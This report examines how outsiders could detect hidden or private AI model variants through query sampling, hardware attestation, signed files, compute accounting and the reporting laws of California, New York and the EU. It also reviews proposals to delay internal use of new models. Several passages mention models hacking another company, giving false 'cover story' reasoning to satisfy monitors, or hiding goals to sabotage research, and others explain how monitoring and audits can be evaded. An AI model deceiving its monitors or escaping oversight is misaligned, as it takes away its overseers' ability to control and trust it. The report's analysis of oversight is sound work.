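Suppose Heron's maker sends a random share p of requests to a different variant. One test query misses the variant with probability 1 − p, so n queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the variant answers one request in a thousand, 1,000 queries have a 36.8% chance of missing it completely, and 3,000 have a 5.0% chance.

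| Share of requests the variant answers | 1,000 queries all miss | 3,000 queries all miss | 10,000 queries all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.03% | 74.1% | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| None of the tester's requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester needs about 3/p queries for a 95% chance of reaching the variant at least once, where p is the chance that any one query reaches it. The middle row uses Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic its planned invisible safeguard in Fable 5 would have affected. But that safeguard would not have applied at random, so a tester asking about chip design would have met it much sooner than one asking about recipes.

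A tester could also reach the variant without recognising it. If only half of the variant's answers looked suspicious, the share of queries that produce a suspicious answer would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, and 3,000 queries would have a 22% chance of producing none. One suspicious answer might be a coincidence, so a careful tester would want several.

The last row matters most for private versions. If the company gives the variant only to named accounts, p is zero for everyone else, and even a million queries from outside would not detect it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and give them the approved model.

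### Attestable Audits, step by step

Hardware attestation checks which software is running without inferring it from the model's answers. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compare the hash with the one they expected.

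Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use this for safety tests. They had in mind a developer who will not hand over the weights and an auditor who will not hand over the questions, since the developer might train the model to pass them. The process has three steps:

1. **Preparing the model.** The developer sends the encrypted weights to an enclave, which can make a smaller, quantized copy. The hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the copy. A developer can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave.
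2. **Running the audit.** The developer loads the encrypted model into a new enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests, and the hardware signs a statement linking the model, the tests and the result. The statement goes into a public log.
3. **Answering users.** Another enclave loads the model and checks its hash against the log. If they don't match, it stops. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer, with a signed statement that links it to the model, the question and the audit result.

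A user of Heron could keep that last statement as evidence. The researchers give the example of a company that runs self-driving cars and has to prove in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run large models, so the researchers used ordinary processors and stored the weights at four bits each. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

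| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the enclave's speed, a 500-word answer would take about six minutes. An ordinary processor cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled that, so the prototype cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. (In their introduction and conclusion, the researchers give 21.7 as the comparison between the prototype and a GPU, but their own prices imply the higher number.)

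Most of this cost came from doing without GPUs, and the researchers expected a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Other measurements found much lower overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on an Nvidia H100 with its enclave features on, and lost less than 3% of throughput when serving 64 requests at once. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model.

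When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the H100's protection did not extend across several GPUs, so it could not be used for models too large for one chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that encrypts the links between GPUs and attests to the whole multi-GPU setup. Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation on Nvidia's recent hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that this protection does not cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips, so companies using those would need another method.

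One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. This removes the need to trust a chip maker. But *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system it identified takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt. That system's proof also covers only a whole-number approximation of the calculation the real service runs.

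### What an attestation has to cover

If Heron's maker publishes a hash of the model file and the hardware confirms it, a customer knows that the expected file is running but not how the model behaves. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, calls this the main weakness of attestation for secret software, because the customer has to trust the developer about everything except the hash. His remedy, similar to that of Schnabl and colleagues, is for an enclave to test the secret file and sign a statement linking its hash to the results. He tried this on a short program with a tool that looks for security flaws, not on a language model, but says that the secret file could also be a set of weights.

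Imamura also points out that a developer could run many audits and reveal only the favourable ones. Every certificate would be genuine, as were the votes for Llama 4 Maverick's experimental version. He suggests that customers or regulators decide in advance which tests they require. Requiring the enclave to log every audit, including those the model failed, would also help.

The first step of Attestable Audits has a similar weakness. The hardware can prove that the enclave made the small copy from the full model, but it can't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 16-bit model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the 4-bit one. If a developer audits the copy and sells the original, somebody still has to show that the copy's safety results hold for the original.

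The weights are also only part of a deployed system. When someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, an attestation of the weights would have stayed valid. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a signature that covers the weights, the system prompt, the input and the output together. Such a signature would have exposed the change to anyone who knew the approved prompt's hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service for confidential AI already does part of this by publishing a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A complete attestation for Fable would also have to cover its classifiers.

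Outsiders also have to trust the company that made the secure hardware. An attacker who extracts the hardware's secret key can sign false statements. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each customer can choose which maker to trust. This makes the audit result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk that the weights are stolen, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

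### Signed files and a service on sale today

A simpler method is to sign the model file. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it is exactly what the developer released. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using Sigstore, an existing system for signing software, to sign other claims along with the file, such as which data and code went into the model and which security scans it passed. A company's computers would then check every outside model before using it, and admit, quarantine or block it depending on the evidence. The paper is a plan with no results yet.

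Signatures mainly protect people who run the model themselves, because customers who use it through an API never receive the file. They would stop an attacker from replacing a popular model with an altered copy, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a signature cannot rule out a backdoor that was in the file when the developer signed it. If Meta had signed Maverick's weights, people could have confirmed that their download came from Meta, but not that it was the model voters had liked.

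At least one AI company, Cohere, already sells attestation to API customers. Its *Remote Attestation* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs in an enclave that includes both the processor and the GPU. Before sending any data, a program on the customer's side checks that the hardware is genuine, that debugging features that could expose the contents are off, and that the software matches an approved version. If any check fails, the program does not connect. Each answer also comes with a certificate that the customer's software can inspect.

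With AMD processors, the customer's program examines the attestation evidence itself and consults Nvidia about the GPU. With Intel processors, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a token that expires after a few minutes. Cohere wrote the software inside the enclave, but says it is open source and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same hashes. The customer therefore has to trust the chip makers and either Cohere or whoever has inspected the code.

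Cohere's list of what the hardware measures includes the firmware, the operating system's core and the software that runs the model, but does not mention the weights separately. A customer who wants to rely on a safety audit would need to ask whether the approved version specifies the exact weights. The certificate is also not linked to a safety test, so it can confirm that the approved software is running but not that anyone has audited the model.

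### Why attestation cannot rule out another model

Even a perfect attestation proves only that a given answer came from a given model, not that the company has no other model. Heron's maker could truthfully attest every answer it gives to the public while running an unrestricted Heron for its chief executive. To rule out a hidden variant, somebody has to account for everything the company runs, including the machines that issue no attestations.

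A first step would be an inventory of every set of weights the company keeps, with its hash, and every configuration in which staff, clients or the public use it. Auditors could then ask why a model on the list had no safety test, or who was using a version without classifiers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider models still in development and versions made for particular customers, which may have different guardrails. Auditors would need something like this list to do that.

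Outsiders would have to trust the company to list everything. Auditors can check the list against random samples of the company's logs and by interviewing staff. An inventory also makes concealment riskier, because an employee who found a running model whose hash was missing from a dated list would have proof that the company had given the auditors a false account. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting such employees and even paying them rewards. They also think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

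As a second check, a company could show how it used all of its chips' computing capacity, leaving none for a secret project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The company would produce verified records of each job without revealing its contents, and the jobs and idle time would have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

Suppose Heron's maker has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 3 million chip-days of work, and the company's records account for 98% of that. The missing 60,000 chip-days equal 2,000 chips running all month. Auditors would want an explanation, because the gap could be faults and idle time or a fairly large training run.

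But a private copy of Heron might need only eight chips. Over the month it would use 240 chip-days, or 0.008% of the total, and nobody would notice it among the missing 2%. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals mainly to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and warn that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. Compute accounting is therefore much better at revealing a secret training run than a secret user, and a private version made by switching off the classifiers or rewriting the system prompt needs no training.

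Accounting for computation is difficult even for an honest company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might report a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the work would seem to be missing, although the company had hidden nothing. A dishonest company could claim that a secret job was only repeated work.

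Baker and colleagues separate the computing work a company declares from the work it does not. For declared work, outsiders need evidence that the chips did the recorded work, which they could perhaps get by rerunning a sample of the jobs on computers they trust. For undeclared work, they need to know that the records cover every known data centre and that the company has no hidden ones. Security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and power meters can help with the known data centres. Finding a hidden one would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers expect that it will be possible to evade the technical methods until they are developed substantially further.

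Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level would cost about $1 million or more, and it could still miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems. The third level could find large secret training runs if the compute accounting were good enough. Only the fourth could detect small ones, or a private system with its safeguards removed. In January 2026 they guessed that the third level might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if major investment began soon.

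Baker and colleagues mention one approach that might work even for a handful of chips. The company would keep every copy of the weights encrypted, and only chips with special security features could decrypt and run them. Those chips would record each use, including a chief executive's private sessions. Outsiders would have to trust the chips and believe that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

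## What the law makes companies report: California, New York and the European Union

Outsiders cannot use technical checks to detect a model they have no access to, so they depend partly on what the law makes companies report. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, most duties depend on whether a company has put the model on the market. None of the three clearly requires a company to list every version it runs or who uses each one.

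### California's confidential summaries

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller model for internal use could fall below the computing threshold even if it were very capable.

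SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so giving a model to staff is not deployment. Neither is giving outsiders access to one mainly for evaluation. A company can do either without publishing a report.

Some duties still apply to internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews the risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting round oversight. If the company assesses whether its own use of a model could cause a catastrophe, it must also send a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in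 writing.

Catastrophic risk here covers only single incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. An executive's use of a private model to outwit competitors or gain political influence would normally fall outside this definition, so the summaries may contain nothing about the dangers of exclusive access.

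The public cannot read the summaries, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law. Companies can file them through a secure portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature and federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

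The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that publication could threaten public safety. That reasoning is sound for details of how a company guards its weights, but outsiders cannot even find out whether a company has filed a summary. By contrast, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence.

### Changed versions and false statements

When a company deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

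The company decides what counts as a substantial modification and explains its method in its framework. SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing used to train them and does not mention system prompts or classifiers, so it is unclear whether switching off a classifier modifies the model at all. No change to a version that stays inside the company triggers a public report. The state would learn of such a change from the next periodic summary, if the company had assessed it.

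SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, so a case against a developer over a selective but defensible estimate would be hard to win.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The penalty provision does not mention smaller developers, although the ban on false statements also applies to them.

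### Who can report a danger in California

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken SB 53.

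Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. The Assembly analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors from the protected group. An engineer who came across a secret model while repairing a server would probably not qualify either. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects employees who report violations of law, and a private model version might be dangerous without being illegal.

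The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share complaints with officers and directors each quarter, but need not share a complaint with an officer accused in it. SB 53 gives no specific protection to employees who go to journalists, although much of what the public knows about unreleased models has come through journalists.

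### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As amended, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses many of SB 53's definitions word for word, including those of "deploy" and "catastrophic risk".

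New York's law also requires companies to send summaries of risk from internal use every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company may propose another schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. It can also write rules that require more information, so it could demand a list of internal versions without a new statute.

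The summaries are probably secret, but the drafting leaves a small doubt. The RAISE Act exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the public records law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The same mismatch appears in the Senate's print of the amendments, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). A court would probably treat it as a drafting mistake, since the law elsewhere provides for confidential submission.

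Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The statement does not identify their models. The rules on changed versions and false statements match California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Workers would have to rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and independent contractors, so an engineer outside the safety team may be better protected in New York than in California.

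### Whether the EU rules reach internal models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. The rules for models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

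A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Once a company sells a model, the AI Office should therefore learn something about how the company used it internally beforehand.

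The rules are less clear if the company never sells the model. The AI Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, which seems to cover use by staff. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. They presented these as possible interpretations, not settled law.

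The main difficulty with the broad reading is that the AI Act applies "putting into service" to systems, while its duties on general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market. Ten employees using a chat window are using a system, but most duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, so those duties would not apply to an ordinary staff assistant.

The EU AI Act's recitals guide its interpretation but are not binding. One of them excludes a company's own model from the Act's model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat any other internal use as placing the model on the market. The duties would therefore probably cover a model that ran a bank's customer accounts but not one that summarised meetings.

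The hardest case is a model that helps build the next commercial model. A regulator could call that work essential to a product, and the company could reply that its staff would have built the product without the model, but more slowly.

The research exemption adds to the doubt. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service, or to models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Testing Heron in a laboratory clearly fits, but asking it to plan a lobbying campaign does not, because that isn't research on Heron or development of it. A company could, however, describe a model that writes training code all day as part of its development work, although this is one of the internal uses that most worry safety researchers.

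The wording favours the narrow reading for a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. The Commission could use the recital to argue that the law covers some internal models, but a company could contest that in court.

Where the model duties do apply, the code has a broader test for changed versions than the American laws. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can be grounds for an update. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

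The European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former workers, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and is a breach, which is harder to establish when it is unclear whether the Act applies.

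| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Model duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Covers a model never sold | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, if developed or operated partly in New York | Doubtful |
| Regular report | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Model report at release, with later updates |
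| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Public | No | Probably not | Mostly not |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | General labour law only | EU directive, including contractors |

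AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two American laws with one in Illinois, which also deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

All three laws make exceptions for government work. The California and New York laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. State regulators may therefore learn little about versions made for intelligence agencies.

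### An unrestricted model for ten executives

Suppose Heron's maker, a large developer, gives its ten most senior executives a version of Heron with the refusals and classifiers removed. The company never sells this version or tells anyone outside about it.

**California.** The company doesn't have to publish anything about the version, because the executives are not third parties. If it has assessed the version's catastrophic risks, it must include the assessment in its next summary to the state. If it has not, its obligations depend on its framework. The company could argue that use by ten people is not "extensive" internal use, or that its assessment of the ordinary Heron covers both versions. A regulator could reply that the framework must address risk from internal use in general, however few the users. Even if the company accepted this, it is unclear whether it would have to report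 who the users were or that they were its leaders.

**New York.** From January, the same arguments will apply if the company develops or operates the model at least partly in the state. An executive's use of the model from a Manhattan office would probably meet that condition. The state could remove the doubt by making a rule.

**European Union.** The outcome depends on whether the executives' version uses the same weights as the public model. If the executives use the Heron that the company already sells in Europe, with the classifiers switched off, the model is on the market, so the model duties apply. If the company has signed the code, it might also have to mention this version when it describes how it uses the model. If the company had trained a separate, stronger model for the executives, the model duties would probably not apply unless that model became essential to a product or affected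 people's rights. If all ten executives worked in California, their use would not even be "own use in the Union".

The company would take a greater legal risk by lying. If it claimed in its California framework that classifiers screened every internal use of its models, the private version would make that claim false. Describing its internal safeguards vaguely would carry much less legal risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

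### Filings and enforcement so far

Because California keeps the internal-use summaries secret, the public does not know how many companies have sent them or what they contain. The Office of Emergency Services must begin annual reports on safety incidents in January 2027, but these will not name companies and need not mention the summaries. By the same date, the state must review its definitions of frontier models and developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 2026.

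The first major test of SB 53 was OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. State officials said the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so breaking into another company's computers is not enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower one.

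New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have made the incident reportable. Deadlines also do little if a company does not notice what its model did. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents.

In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI may have broken SB 53 with its latest releases. The group told Fortune that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an outside group's accusation, not a finding by the state. If it is right, California can punish this kind of violation under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

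Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena demands information and does not accuse the company of violating SB 53. The state may still learn more about OpenAI's internal models from the subpoena than it did from the reporting rules. By early December nobody appeared to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or a European Commission decision about a model used only inside a company.

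### What a fuller report could contain

The laws require companies to report on risk but let them decide most of what the reports contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table gives one question from each category and the burden of answering it.

| Category | Example | Cost of disclosure |
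|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to its internally deployed models? | Reveals research strategy, and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Reveals working methods, and may attract criticism if the share is low |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether its models can consistently fool its monitors? | May show attackers, or a misaligned model, where the weaknesses are |
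| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | May expose weak internal controls and damage the company's reputation |

A sudden rise in the computing share could show outsiders that AI was taking over more of the company's research. A low rate of human review would mean that a model could alter its successor with little chance of anyone noticing. Testing monitors has already proved useful. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

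Charnock and colleagues think most of the drawbacks of disclosure are manageable. A company could publish a general summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details. It could also delay disclosing sensitive facts, such as how an internal model is related to a public one, until after the release. They concede that private reporting cannot remove every drawback, since a regulator may also dislike what a company reports. Companies might also avoid examining their own practices closely if they had to disclose the results.

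They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a regular report to a section in a system card, because a card appears only when a company releases something and can miss internal work unrelated to that release. A company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report.

For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, the researchers pick four questions to answer first:

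- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- How much of the training process do human experts review?

These are sensible priorities for preventing accidents and sabotage by AI, but they could miss the ten executives. They leave out the question about access, and the private Heron has the same abilities as the public one. The question about safeguards would reveal the private version only if the company answered separately for each version. Charnock and colleagues also considered making companies disclose the number of their internal deployments, but gave this a lower priority. For finding hidden versions, both the number of deployments and the list of users should be near the top.

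The researchers acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these answers without access to the models and the company's systems. They argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them if the truth came out. That risk may deter a company whose staff know what it is running and feel free to report it, but it is a much weaker deterrent when only ten executives know about their private version.

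## Proposals for narrowing the gap between internal and public models

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a minimum wait before a company may use its newest model to build the next one. No law in California, New York or the European Union sets such a wait. Two days after Amodei's proposal, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the wait should begin only once the public could use the model. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government test and block models, and researchers have proposed stricter company rules, wider sharing and deeper audits.

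### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors with no human involved. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later make the period much longer. Staff could still use the new model for other work and continue their AI research with the old one.

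Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He compares it to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical stage, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

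Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but wants a longer wait. Using its model of AI progress, the group estimates that with a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI that can do all AI research would arrive about two months later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians, and the uncertainty is large.

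The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant on its own.

### Public release first

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's proposal but would add the condition that a company could not use a model to build its successor until that model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

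Suppose Heron finishes training on 1 January and its maker needs 60 days to prepare a public version, which goes on sale on 2 March.

| Rule | Earliest date Heron may help build its successor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment: 14 days after training | 15 January |
| Amodei's proposal: 60 days after training | 2 March |
| Amodei's proposal: 90 days after training | 1 April |
| Patel's amendment: 90 days after public release | 31 May |

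Patel's proposal would not require companies to release every model, or to release any model without safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also on sale. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so under the proposal Mythos 5 could have begun helping with its successor on 7 September, or later if the weeks when the public lost access did not count. Patel also accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up while American companies waited.

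Brinton had proposed a simpler rule a week earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He thought this would let companies keep most of their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China, but did not think it would slow progress enough by itself.

Both men want to close the release gap, which Patel expects to grow. To sell a model, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud firms and train the model for jobs such as making slides. Little of this work helps it build the next model. If each release also put people out of work, a company could avoid some public anger by keeping its best model to itself.

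Patel's evidence includes a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, and heavy internal use does not prove that a company will stop selling its best models. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November.

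### Is a model too unsafe to sell also too unsafe to use?

Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside their companies because they consider them too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to be used to build its successor. It could poison the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in the isolated computers meant to contain that model. The successor would have all the first model's dangerous abilities, and more. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. For example, a company can't trust its monitors to catch a group of rogue agents in its own data centre if they can't catch a customer making a bioweapon.

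The claim about a subset is the weak point, because internal and public use can carry different risks. When a company sells a model, strangers can try to misuse it, and some will spend weeks looking for a way past the classifiers. Inside the company, the users are employees it can identify and watch, and the model's own behaviour may be the greater danger. A model with a hidden goal might behave well for millions of customers and sabotage research only when it had access to the training code. That kind of danger led METR to call for checks before internal use.

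Whether Patel is right therefore depends on why the company is holding the model back. If Heron's maker fears only that determined users will get past its bioweapons filter, it can reasonably let staff use Heron while it improves the filter. If the company doubts it can control Heron at all, it should not let Heron work on its successor. Many of the insiders who spoke to Mills had doubts about control, and described models that gave a false "cover story" as their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Patel's argument is convincing for models like these.

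In the LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) restates the argument without assuming that the risks are alike. On this version, releasing a model is risky but using it for self-improvement is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. AdamYedidia was sceptical about releasing very powerful models and now cautiously supports it, but would rather stop frontier development altogether.

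AdamYedidia was less convinced that 90 days on the market without incident would show that a model was safe for self-improvement. That doubt seems justified, because if the public version refused to do advanced AI research, as Patel would allow, the public could learn nothing about how the model behaves when doing it. Fable also sends flagged requests to another model, so its customers never see how Mythos would have answered them. Public use would still reveal many faults, because millions of people try things that a company's testers never thought of.

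A more serious objection is that the rule would give a company in a race a new reason to release a model before it was ready, because each day spent on safeguards would also delay the successor. Patel wants companies to take the time they need, but his rule would not make them do so. The rule would be safer if someone outside the company had to agree that the public version was ready.

### Keeping the best models inside

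The opposite plan would keep the strongest models inside the leading companies. Mills reports that outsiders might get some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. The advantage is that, without access to the models, criminals could not jailbreak them and competitors could not train their own models on the answers.

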